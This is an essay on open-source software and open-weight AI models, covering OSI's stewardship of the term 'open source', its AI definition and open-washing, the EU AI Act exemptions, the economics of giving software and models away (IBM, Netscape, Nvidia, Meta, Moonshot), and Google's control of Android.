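Raymond and Perens had tried to own the phrase "open source" by applying for a certification mark, a trademark that others may use if their products meet the owner's standard. They wanted to be able to threaten Microsoft or anyone else who abused the term. They gave up in June 1999. Raymond (1999), in *Announcement of `OSI Certified Open Source' mark*, explained that the US trademark office would almost certainly find the phrase too descriptive, partly because the campaign had made it so familiar. OSI offered an "OSI Certified" mark instead and asked people not to buy software that was called open source but didn't meet the definition.

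This worked surprisingly well. A later version of Raymond's essay, *The Origins of `Open Source’*, says that the serious abuse he had feared had not appeared by November 2000. Michael Tiemann, president of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), described the routine in its *Will The Real Open Source CRM Please Stand Up?* (2007). Every two or three months, OSI heard about a company misusing the term and sent it a polite letter. The letter asked whether the company really wanted to explain to customers that they would not get the freedoms they expected. Most companies apologised and found another way to describe their product, and one or two changed their licence.

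The letters had no legal force, but a company that called its product open source was trying to attract people who cared about the term, and those people could read the licence themselves. Checking was also easy, because once OSI had approved a licence, every program under it passed. OSI published its first formal list in 1999, and governments and standards bodies began referring to it.

From about 2006 some companies stopped apologising. Tiemann named SugarCRM, SplendidCRM and Centric CRM, which all sold software for managing customer relationships. According to Tech Monitor, Centric's marketing chief answered that its licence was not OSI-approved "but it is open source". Tiemann could only ask the press, analysts and other vendors to reserve the term for approved licences. SugarCRM moved to the GPL later that year.

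Large companies have been some of the definition's most useful defenders. When several database makers adopted licences that barred cloud providers from selling their software as a service, OSI published its *Affirmation of the Open Source Definition* (2019), which recognises OSI as the definition's steward. Amazon Web Services signed it, as did Debian and Mozilla. Amazon was the cloud provider those database makers most wanted to stop, so in this case the sixth condition protected a very large company from smaller ones.

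The Open Source Initiative (OSI) once thought a court had given firmer backing to its definition of "open source". Neo4j, a database company, released a product under the AGPL plus an extra clause restricting sale. A competitor, PureThink, and its associates removed the extra clause and advertised the result as "free and open source". The trial court found this advertising false, and in 2022 an appeals court agreed. In *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source*, the OSI took the ruling to confirm that "open source" is a term of art for a particular type of licence.

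In *The Open Source Initiative Did Not Win Neo4j v. PureThink*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2022) shows fairly convincingly that the case did not give OSI legal authority over the term "open source". PureThink's claim was false because it had no right to remove the restrictive clause from Neo4j's license, and both sides had agreed to argue the case on that basis. Neither court mentioned OSI. The trial court even described Neo4j's version, which kept the clause, as released under "an open source license". The appeals ruling is marked as not for publication, so it sets no precedent.

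### A definition for AI

OSI's list of licences is not much of a test for AI models. A developer can put an approved licence such as MIT on a file of weights and publish nothing else, and the licence is just as valid. OSI therefore spent about two years on a separate definition, which it released in October 2024. To qualify as Open Source AI, a system must give people the same four freedoms as free software, and its developer must publish three things:

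- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". This covers where the data came from and how the developers selected, labelled and processed it, with a list of whatever others can download or buy.
- **Code:** the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the model, under an OSI-approved licence.
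- **Parameters:** the weights, on terms that meet OSI's principles.

The developer does not have to publish the data itself, and most of the dispute was about this. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* acknowledges that OSI's own review of what people need to study and modify a model had listed data alongside code and weights. An early draft of the definition required enough detail to "recreate" an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". The final text dropped both phrases, but ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) reports that Mozilla's head of AI strategy still quoted them when she welcomed the definition.

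OSI argued that training data is not the equivalent of source code, because researchers do not necessarily go back to the data when they want to change a trained model. It also made a legal argument, which the conference organiser All Things Open published. European law lets developers train on copyrighted text in some circumstances but not redistribute it. OSI said that if the definition required developers to release their data, open-source developers would be limited to smaller datasets, and nobody could build an open-source model on medical records.

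The legal problem is worse than the one Netscape had. Before publishing its browser code, Netscape removed parts it had licensed from other companies, and volunteers wrote replacements. But an AI developer cannot remove a million copyrighted books from a trained model without retraining it.

But it does not follow that such a model should be called open source. The Free Software Foundation, which was working on its own criteria, said in October 2024 that a developer might have good moral reasons to withhold medical data, and that the model would then be non-free but perhaps excusable. This seems to me the cleaner answer, because a definition can be based on what people are able to do with a model without judging the developer.

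Kuhn, who works at the Software Freedom Conservancy, argued that the definition eroded the meaning of "open source" because a model could qualify even if its developer withheld what others needed to reproduce it. Whether a system is "substantially equivalent" is also hard to check in practice. A university could follow the published description of a small model and examine the result, but nobody will do this for one of the largest models because it costs too much.

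Meta objected from the other side, telling reporters that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that older definitions did not fit such complex models. Meta was also one of OSI's sponsors, along with Google, Microsoft and Amazon, while the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave OSI a grant to reduce its dependence on them. Despite its sponsorship, Meta did not get the definition it wanted. When OSI tried the definition on about a dozen existing models, five passed, including Ai2's Olmo and an older Google model, T5. Meta's Llama 2 failed, as did models from Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. BLOOM, which an international group of researchers had built very openly, would have passed with a different licence; its own prohibited a list of harmful uses.

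Critics had little success inside OSI. In its March 2025 board election, Kuhn and the Red Hat lawyer Richard Fontana ran on a platform that included repealing the AI definition. OSI disqualified both because they would not sign its board agreement as written, and it did not publish the votes cast for them. OSI may have been entitled to do this, but winning this way hurt it because it relies on other people accepting its authority.

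### Llama and "open-washing"

Meta had been calling its Llama models open source since 2023, although their licence breached the fifth and sixth conditions by excluding the largest competitors and banning some uses. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". OSI objected repeatedly, much as it had to the software vendors in 2007, but Meta kept using the term. Few of Llama's users seem to have minded. They wanted a strong model they could run themselves, and most were too small for the restriction on competitors to affect them.

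Researchers call it open-washing when a developer describes a system as open to gain goodwill or lighter regulation but withholds what people would need to examine or rebuild it. The most careful measurements come from Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse at Radboud University. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), they scored more than 45 systems on 14 features, including the training data, code, documentation and licence, and judged each feature open, partly open or closed. Many systems that called themselves open source were open-weight at best, and developers were especially secretive about data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that openness is a matter of degree and that any rule based on a single feature, such as the licence, is easy to game. Their group now continues the scoring in the European Open Source AI Index.

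David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued more broadly in *Nature* in 2024 that even a fully documented model does little to spread power when a few companies own the data centres and the software tools that everyone uses for training. On this view, the word "open" would mislead even if OSI's definition were perfect, because it suggests that outsiders can compete.

In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) use "definitional power" to mean the authority to determine what openness is and whose interpretation counts. They worry that large technology companies have too much of it. OSI and Mozilla compete for the same authority, and each employs a co-author of the paper.

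In August 2026, Mozilla, which grew out of Netscape's 1998 release, examined sixteen notable open releases. None came with the data recipe that OSI's definition of open source AI asks for, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A note beneath the finding instead lists the ten conditions for software licences, which don't mention training data. The finding covers only prominent releases, and in the report's introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for publishing its model's weights, data and training code.

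The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) points out that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's figures carry an OSI-approved licence. OSI takes this as a sign that developers want to meet the community's expectations. It could equally mean that an MIT licence is an easy way to look open, since it doesn't require developers to disclose anything.

Some large developers have recently become more careful about calling their models "open source". In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. When Meta released a new model in August 2026, he called it "open-weight". The *New York Times* called it "open-source", which annoyed the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who wrote *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* in response. Moonshot AI, which used to describe its models as open source, now also says "open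 weight". Most software companies that got OSI's letter similarly kept their terms and changed the description. OSI has tried to limit such relabeling. Its AI definition says that "Open Source weights" must also come with the code and data information, but it doesn't restrict the use of "open weights".

### What the label is worth in European law

The EU's AI Act exempts general-purpose models released under a "free and open-source licence" from some of the requirements for entering the European market. Their developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

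To get this relief, a developer has to meet several conditions:

- The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model.
- The weights must be public, along with information about the model's architecture and use.
- The developer cannot charge for the model, though it may sell optional services around it.
- The model must not pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

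The last condition excludes some of the best-known open-weight models, whatever their licence. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 probably falls below it. The usual estimate is six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of training text. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3 would have used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

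Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if its restrictions begin once a company has a certain number of users, as in Llama's licence. But the Commission accepts narrow, proportionate bans on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, which the sixth condition of the Open Source Definition has never allowed. Developers also don't have to publish anything like OSI's data information, only the summary that every provider must publish. Nobel and colleagues criticise the Act for oversimplifying openness, citing a passage in its preamble about open-source licences that cover the weights.

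A separate exemption covers finished AI systems, such as an app built on a model. An open-source system falls outside the Act unless it is high-risk, prohibited or required to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems and banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. Publishing the code of such an app does not exempt its developer from the ban. The Commission's proposal for the amendment included no changes to the conditions for open-source models.

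OSI has no role in applying any of these rules. The Commission decides whether a general-purpose model's licence counts as free and open-source under the Act, and a developer that disagrees can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

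## Why companies give software and models away

Whatever a company calls its release, it is giving away something it could have tried to sell. In 2002 large public companies such as IBM and Sun were paying whole teams of programmers to write code that anyone could copy. Joel Spolsky, who had co-founded a small software company, argued in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), on his blog Joel on Software, that these companies were giving away one product to sell more of another.

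### Complements

Two products are complements if people tend to buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Spolsky's example is that cheaper flights to Miami fill more hotel rooms there. A Miami hotel owner would therefore like airlines to compete until fares are barely above the cost of flying a passenger. Spolsky advised companies to "commoditize" their complements, which means deliberately creating that kind of competition.

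When Microsoft licensed the operating system DOS to IBM, it made sure the licence was not exclusive, then sold the same system to the many manufacturers that copied IBM's design. These manufacturers undercut one another until PCs were cheap and barely profitable to make, but every PC still needed an operating system. A company can do much the same to a type of software by releasing a free version, because it is hard to charge for something that others give away.

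The motive can also be defensive. In *Laws of Tech*, the essayist Gwern describes companies that try to dominate one layer of a technology while encouraging so much competition in adjacent layers that no other monopolist can emerge there. Such a company may gain from a release even if its sales don't rise that year.

In the same month as Spolsky's essay, the economists Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, published a more formal account. They separated companies that sell products around a project other people have written from companies that release code of their own. A release makes sense, they wrote, if it raises profit on a complement by more than the profit the company would have made from the code. With a term added for the help that competitors get, the condition is:

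**ΔQ × m > L + R**

- **ΔQ** is the extra quantity of the complement that the company sells because of the release.
- **m** is its profit margin on each unit.
- **L** is the licence income it gives up.
- **R** is the profit it loses because rivals can use the release too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes servers and earns $20 million a year from licensing its own operating system. It expects that giving the system away would sell another 10,000 servers at a margin of $4,000 each, for a gain of $40 million. But other server makers would ship the system too and take 3,000 of the company's existing sales, worth $12 million. Together with the lost license revenue, the release would cost $32 million, leaving the company $8 million ahead. If those rivals also won a third of the new buyers, the gain would fall to about $27 million, and the company should keep charging.

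Now suppose that hardly anyone wants the operating system and it earns only $2 million. The company would give up $14 million in total, so it should release the code even in the worse case. That is why Lerner and Tirole thought companies would be most tempted to release code when they were too small to compete in its market, or had fallen behind and were about to drop out.

They also expected companies to spend too little on open projects, because each company pays the whole cost of its contribution but shares the benefit with everyone else in the industry. To fix this, they proposed a consortium of the companies that benefit.

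A company can get the strategy wrong by commoditising its own product. Sun Microsystems sold servers and workstations, so it had reason to pay for free software that ran on them. But it also promoted Java, which let the same program run on any company's hardware. Spolsky asked how Sun would make money if both software and hardware became commodities. Cheap machines running Linux took much of its business, and in 2009 Oracle agreed to buy it for about $7.4 billion, as a former Sun administrator recalls in peteridah's *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*.

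### IBM's billion dollars

IBM was at first unsure about open source. When it released a mail program called SecureMailer in the late 1990s, its chairman, Louis Gerstner, phoned to ask whether the program would compete with Lotus Notes, which IBM sold. In December 2000, Gerstner announced that IBM would invest $1 billion in Linux. According to Linux Today's *Ch@nnelWeb*, he reasoned that Linux was growing twice as fast as Windows NT, Microsoft's server system, and by some estimates would overtake it by 2004.

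IBM spent much of the money on its own products. LinuxDevices' *IBM* (2002), which reprints a CNET story, lists getting Linux to run on all of IBM's servers, adapting IBM's software to Linux, training its consultants, and buying full-page newspaper advertisements. IBM left Linux distributions to companies such as Red Hat. It sold servers that ran Linux, closed business software that ran on it, and services to make them work together. According to Schonfeld (2002), software brought in 15% of IBM's revenue in 2001 but a third of its gross profit.

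*IBM and Linux* quotes Bill Zeitler, who ran IBM's server business, as saying a year after the announcement that IBM had "recouped most of it in the first year" through sales of software and systems. IBM claimed $1 billion in 2002 revenue from Linux-based hardware, software and services. Its director of Linux marketing told eWEEK that software revenue from Linux systems had more than doubled in a year, but would not say how much of the $1 billion came from software.

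These figures are weaker evidence than they look. They are sales, not profits, and some of the customers would have bought an IBM server anyway and run it on AIX, IBM's own version of Unix. ΔQ counts only the sales that would not have happened without Linux, a number that nobody outside IBM could have known and that IBM may not have known either. A billion dollars was only a little over 1% of IBM's $86 billion in revenue for 2001.

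IBM's billion was not much of a gift to open source. A ZDNet columnist, excerpted by Webster (2005), complained that little of it had reached the people behind Apache, MySQL or Samba, which IBM relied on to make Linux useful. The complaint is a bit unfair about Apache, since Lerner and Tirole mention that IBM hired several of its contributors. But it fits the theory, because IBM had reason to pay for whatever helped sell its own servers and software. IBM also gave up no licence income from Linux, because other people had written it. L was therefore zero apart from any lost AIX sales, which IBM would probably have lost anyway.

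### Netscape

Netscape gave up little when it published its browser code in 1998, since the browser was already free. But the release could do little to bring the extra server software sales that Netscape hoped for. Internet Explorer was also free, so browser prices could hardly fall further and attract more server customers.

Spolsky suggested two other reasons for the release. Outside programmers might take over some of the cost of developing the browser, and a surviving rival would stop Microsoft from controlling the web and charging for it some other way, such as through the price of Windows. He then admitted that Netscape's managers probably didn't know what they were doing, and that its programmers had stumbled on a plan that suited the company.

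Outside developers were slow to help. Lerner and Tirole count about two dozen postings from them in the first year. The browser's parts depended on one another so heavily that a newcomer could not easily work on just one. The first licence Netscape proposed also put people off, because it let the company make their contributions proprietary. AOL bought Netscape, and the server business that was supposed to benefit did badly and was soon gone. The code did better and eventually became Firefox. So a release can bring in more than it costs and still be far too small to save a company whose main products are losing.

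### Companies with something else to sell

Among the companies that release model weights, Nvidia has the most obvious complement. Every model needs chips to run, and Nvidia sells most of the chips that data centres use for this. It has no large business selling access to models, so L is small. Nvidia's Nemotron models can run on rivals' chips too, but Nvidia's market share is large enough for it to keep most of the benefit. In July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights. As peteridah points out, every organisation that downloads and runs a model becomes a buyer of chips.

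Huang was careful to add that the world needs closed models too. The closed labs are among Nvidia's largest customers, and they would buy fewer chips if free models took enough of their revenue. Investors have also worried that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. In January 2025, about a month after DeepSeek released the weights of a strong model that had apparently been cheap to train, Nvidia temporarily lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value.

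IBM is doing roughly what it did with Linux, except that it now pays to develop the model. Its Granite models have 30 billion parameters or fewer, which makes them fairly cheap to build, and customers often run them on their own machines for specific jobs. IBM sells consulting and software to go with them. RedMonk, which counts IBM among its clients, says a customer who builds on Granite is tied more closely to IBM than one who builds on another company's model.

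Alibaba and Google run large cloud businesses, and RedMonk thinks that both develop models partly to attract customers to them. The link between models and sales is looser for them than for Nvidia, because a customer who likes Alibaba's Qwen can run it on Amazon's servers. Alibaba has then paid to develop the model, while Amazon collects the hosting fees. This may be why both companies release small models more freely than large ones. Google releases the Gemma models, which it distils from Gemini, but does not release Gemini itself. Alibaba put a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the Apache licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version.

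Amazon has been less active in developing models, and in late 2025 Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, argued against giving them away. "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," he told analysts. Amazon can take this position because it rents out machines on which customers run other companies' open models. It gets much of the benefit of a release without paying for the training, which Lerner and Tirole would have called free-riding.

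How far a free model commoditises the others depends on how easily customers can switch. Spolsky wanted to leave Internet Explorer for Mozilla, but he was too used to a keyboard shortcut that Mozilla lacked. A company whose software sends text to a model and gets text back can often switch more easily, although it still has to check that the new model does the job. If switching is easier, open weights should push prices down faster than free office software did, which would help chipmakers and hurt anyone whose only product is a model.

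### Moonshot and DeepSeek

Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are much closer to that position. They have no advertising business or large cloud to make money from a free model, and they may lose paying customers to other companies that host it. On a simple reading of the condition, they should keep their weights private.

A company short of computing power gives up less by letting others host its model, since it could not serve all the customers itself. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it did not have the machines to serve them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes open weights as a way to "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China since 2022,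 though Chan does not think they fully explain why Chinese developers release so much.

Moonshot still sells subscriptions and API access, and the attention from a free model presumably brings in some of those customers. But the scarcity argument holds only while chips are scarce. If Moonshot could buy all the chips it wanted, it could serve the customers it loses to other hosts. K3's licence terms are tighter than its predecessor's, which suggests that Moonshot already worries about this.

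The Chinese government covers part of the gap. RedMonk says that an $8 billion state fund for AI helps to subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, another open-weight developer. How much each company has received is unclear, and $8 billion is not much when split among several developers of large models. The state has different reasons from the companies. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing in AI, and a government may value other countries' reliance on Chinese models even if no Chinese company earns anything from it. RedMonk credits the money with greatly advancing Chinese models so far, but leaves open how far the support will extend as costs accumulate.

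### Meta from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta has changed its position more visibly than any other of these companies. In February 2023, it released the first Llama model to researchers who applied for access. That July, it released Llama 2 for "research and commercial use" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). Meta made nearly all its money from advertising and sold no access to its models, so it had no licence income to lose.

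Mark Zuckerberg made this argument himself in 2024. He said that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), whereas a release would undercut a closed provider's revenue. He also expected competition to stay close enough that Meta would not lose a large advantage over the next best model by giving any one model away. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes the passage. In terms of the condition, he was saying that both L and R were small.

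The left side of the condition is harder to fill in. Better AI may keep people on Instagram for longer and so sell more advertising, but Meta could have put Llama into Instagram without publishing it. Advertising explains how Meta could afford to give Llama away better than why it did. A defensive motive is more convincing. Meta had built its apps for phones whose rules Apple set, and Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing for Open-Source AI* reports his complaint about those rules. If many companies offered good models, none of them could restrict Meta the way Apple had.

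In 2025 critics alleged that test answers had got into the training data for Llama 4, and Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, its largest Llama model. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as its chief AI officer. It also offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

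Meta announced the new team's first model, Muse Spark, in *Introducing Muse Spark* on 8 April 2026. It kept the weights private and, according to *Life After Llama*, did not even disclose the number of parameters. People could use Muse Spark free in Meta's apps, and selected partners got early access to an API, which put Meta in competition with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Meta now had, or at least hoped to have, licence income to lose. It did not close its models because it had taken the lead, since Muse Spark ranked fourth on a widely used index of model performance.

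Four months later Meta partly reversed itself. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model and released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market. Nolan suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness also gave it a political argument.

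Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same day, argues that a few companies should not control powerful AI. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in it and no mention of advertising. The essay says Meta plans to give billions of people free versions of its AI and auction computing power to those who want more. If that works, Meta's complement will be computing time as well as advertising, and its position will look more like Google's than it did in 2023.

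Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the larger model would follow "in coming weeks", but it took more than nine weeks. On 15 October Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. The model fits on two well-equipped Mac desktops, and seven hosting services offered it on the first day. Meta released it under a custom licence that limits commercial use, rather than the Apache licence it used for Glimmer.

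A few days earlier Meta had announced Muse Wonder, a stronger model, and kept it closed. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) ranks Muse Wonder about level with the best OpenAI and Google models then available. He thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and notes that Meta had already released version 1.3. Muse Spark Open was easily the strongest American open-weight model, but it ranked behind Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, which had both been out for about two months or more.

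### How long a company's openness lasts

Meta made Muse Spark 1.2, its best product in August, free to download in October, once it had something better to sell. The condition predicts this, because a model's licence income (L) falls when its developer brings out a stronger one, and what rivals can learn from it (R) shrinks once they have matched it. Eventually L + R drops below what the release is worth, and the developer publishes the weights.

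If that is right, the delay before a release is a rough measure of how much the developer still hopes to earn from the model. Meta published the weights of its early Llama models on the day it announced them, but waited 96 days to publish those of the largest version of Llama 3.1. RedMonk finds that American developers often take a hundred days or more, when they release weights at all, while Chinese developers usually take 10 to 14 days. It attributes the early delays mostly to safety reviews and the recent ones to commercial reasons. This is hard to confirm from outside, since a company can give safety as its reason in both cases.

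Other developers have gone back and forth. OpenAI opened GPT-2, closed GPT-3 and released open weights again in 2025. Alibaba did the reverse of Moonshot and opened part of a model it had first kept closed. None of these companies made a lasting commitment, so users are safer treating each release as a separate decision. Users keep the weights they have downloaded but cannot count on the next version being open. This matters more for models than for most software, because a two-year-old model is usually much worse than a new one, while a two-year-old database may still do everything its users need.

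Meta is only one company, and it had other reasons to change course, including the failure of Llama 4 and a new team that wanted to prove itself. It also closed Muse Spark while it was behind its competitors, although Lerner and Tirole's argument implies that it would have released the model. They would probably answer that a company with a serious chance of selling its product is not about to leave the market, even if it is behind.

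### Training costs and shared code

Spolsky thought it was nonsense to say that open source worked because code was cheap, since even volunteers could have spent their time on another project. He quotes a Linux developer who put proprietary software at $50 to $200 per line of finished code. Lerner and Tirole cite a survey of 25 million lines of open-source code in 3,149 projects. At those prices, the code would have cost between $1.25 billion and $5 billion, which is in the same range as the "billions" that deterred Garman.

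But no single company had to pay all that money. Nearly 13,000 people had contributed to those projects. The busiest tenth wrote 72% of the code, but they worked for many different employers and contributed a little at a time over years. Most wrote the parts that they or their employers needed. When IBM adopted Linux, it got nearly a decade of other people's work and only had to add what its own servers needed.

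One company usually pays to train a large model before it knows how good the model will be. Outsiders can fine-tune the model, but their work does little to reduce the cost of training the next one from scratch. The developer has to pay again for each new generation, while its competitors can use the old one for free.

Garman's remark runs together two decisions that are worth separating. Once a company has trained a model, the money is gone whether it publishes the weights or not, and only L and R count against a release. But a company that means to give its next model away must also expect the complement to cover the cost of training, C. That is a harder condition to meet:

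**ΔQ × m > C + R**

Nvidia can probably recover the cost of giving away even fairly large models, because a small increase in chip sales is worth a great deal. IBM can recover it by keeping its models small. A start-up with no complementary product to sell needs investors or a government to cover the shortfall.

Training costs are falling. Meta says that Muse Spark matched one of its Llama 4 models using less than a tenth of the computing power to train, and distillation makes small models like Glimmer cheaper still. So companies can probably afford to keep releasing models that are small or somewhat out of date, even if the best ones become too expensive to give away. Some developers are also trying to get large users to share the cost. Meta and Moonshot both now require big commercial users of their newest open-weight models to sign a separate agreement, a condition that the Open Source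 Definition would not allow.

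## How companies keep control around open code and open weights

Google does not need an agreement like Meta's or Moonshot's for the source code of Android, its phone operating system. Any company may download the code, change it and sell phones that run it, without paying Google or asking permission. But a phone maker that wanted Google's apps on its phones had to sign a contract, separate from Android's licence, promising not to sell even one device with a version of Android that Google had not approved.

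### Android's open code and closed apps

In 2005, Google bought the start-up that first developed Android. Google publishes the source code of new versions through the Android Open Source Project, mostly under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. This code covers the basic functions of a phone. Google's own apps are closed source, and a manufacturer needs a contract with Google to include them on its phones. These apps include the Play Store, where people get most of their other apps.

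Google considers such a contract only if the phone is "compatible". According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility program overview*, the manufacturer of a compatible phone builds its software from the public code, follows a long document of requirements, and runs a free set of automated tests. Google writes the requirements after consulting manufacturers. One requirement is that every phone must have a camera.

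According to the Android Open Source Project's *Compatibility Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the compatibility tests are optional, because anyone can use the code to build any kind of device. But a manufacturer that skips the tests cannot use the Android name or get the Play Store, and one that passes them still has to apply for a Play Store licence. Google also uses this licence to retire old versions of Android. It cannot stop anyone from selling phones with obsolete versions, so it refuses to license the store for those phones.

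The tests help app developers by holding phones to a common standard. Developers cannot try their apps on thousands of different phones, and without a standard they would spend much of their time working around the differences. The European Commission objected only to what Google required of manufacturers beyond the tests.

### The European case

In July 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. By then Android ran on about 80% of smart mobile devices, and the Play Store accounted for more than 90% of the apps people downloaded to them. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) describes three kinds of contract:

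- **Distribution agreements.** A manufacturer that wanted the Play Store also had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser.
- **Anti-fragmentation agreements.** These contained the ban on unapproved versions of Android, which the Commission calls forks.
- **Revenue-share agreements.** Google paid some large manufacturers and phone networks a share of its advertising revenue if they installed no rival search app on any of their Android devices.

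The ban on forks mattered most for open source. Amazon had built a fork called Fire OS from Android's public code, as the licence allowed. But a manufacturer that sold even one Fire OS model would have lost the Play Store on all its Android models, and manufacturers told the Commission that they could not do without the store. The Commission found evidence that the ban had kept several large manufacturers from selling Fire OS devices.

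Google's payments had a similar effect. A rival search company that wanted its engine on a few of a manufacturer's device models would have had to make up for the Google money the manufacturer lost on all of them.

The Commission compared Android and Windows phones to show that pre-installed apps affect which search engine people use. In 2016, people made more than 95% of their searches on Android devices through Google, whose search app came installed. On Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing, Google's share was under 25%. People who chose Windows phones may have liked Microsoft's products more than most, but that can hardly explain a gap of seventy points.

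Google argued that it needed the bundle to pay for Android and the ban on forks to keep Android from splitting into incompatible versions. The Commission answered that the Play Store alone brought in billions of dollars a year. On forks, it said that Google could require compatibility on phones with its own apps without forbidding the same manufacturers to sell other phones that ran forks. This second answer is hard to rebut, because an incompatible phone without the Play Store might annoy its buyer but wouldn't affect how well apps ran on other people's phones.

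Google appealed twice. In September 2022 the EU's General Court threw out the finding on revenue sharing but upheld the rest, and set the fine at €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dismissed Google's final appeal. In *Google Android* (2026), the court accepted that people tend to stay with pre-installed apps, and that the anti-fragmentation agreements could limit the market for incompatible versions of Android and so strengthen Google's position.

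In October 2018, Google announced changes to its contracts in *Complying with the EC's Android decision*. Manufacturers could now sell phones running Android forks in Europe and still get Google's apps for their other phones. They could also license Google's other apps without Search or Chrome, but for a fee.

This did not make forks popular, since they still came without the Play Store. In 2019, American sanctions stopped Google from supplying apps for Huawei's new phones. Huawei kept using Android's public code, but its sales outside China collapsed. The missing apps were only part of the reason, because later sanctions also cut off Huawei's supply of chips.

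### Android since 2025

The court case concerned Google's contracts with manufacturers. Since then Google has also changed how it develops the code and how people install apps.

Google used to develop a few parts of Android in public, such as the Bluetooth software, and most of the rest in a private copy that only companies with a licence for its apps could see. In March 2025 it moved all development to the private copy. Google told Android Authority that keeping the two copies in sync wasted its engineers' time, and the site's *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private* (2025) gives convincing examples of small changes that clashed when Google tried to merge them. Most companies that build their own versions of Android lost little, because they start from finished releases. But outsiders who want to follow or contribute to Android now work from code that is weeks or months old.

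The wait for Android's source code grew longer in 2026. Google used to publish the source four times a year, usually within days of sending a new version to its own Pixel phones. It now publishes twice a year, according to Android Authority's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026), although security fixes still come out monthly. The Apache licence allows these delays, but the GPL requires Google to supply the source for Android's kernel, which is a version of Linux.

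The newest rules apply to app developers. Android users have always been able to install an app from a website or a friend, which is called sideloading. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to prove their identity and register their apps. Google (2025) planned to apply this from September 2026 to any app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand.

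The narrower rule that took effect on 30 September 2026 covers only apps from participating stores (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Google will extend it worldwide from January 2027, starting with seven large stores and expanding over several months to every source of apps, including sideloading and open-source catalogues. Google says registered apps already make up more than 99% of installs (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government ID.

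Google says its registration rules for Android apps are meant to protect people from scammers who talk them into installing harmful apps. People can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls an "advanced flow", which includes deliberate obstacles, and developers can also install them from a computer. The campaign Keep Android Open therefore goes too far when it says the rules will irrevocably block people from running the software they choose. It has a better point about developers, who could once distribute an app to any number of strangers on equal terms with a large company and now must register with Google to do so.

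### Red Hat

Red Hat has less power over its customers than Google has over phone makers. It sells Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a version of Linux for companies' servers, although nearly all the code in it is free. Customers pay for a tested combination of programs, about ten years of security fixes, and help when a server fails. They also pay for certification. Makers of servers and business software test their products on particular versions of Red Hat's system and promise to support them there. A bank that runs its accounts on such software is therefore reluctant to move to a system on which the software may not be tested or supported. Red Hat passed $1 billion in annual revenue in 2012, and IBM bought it in 2019 for $34 billion.

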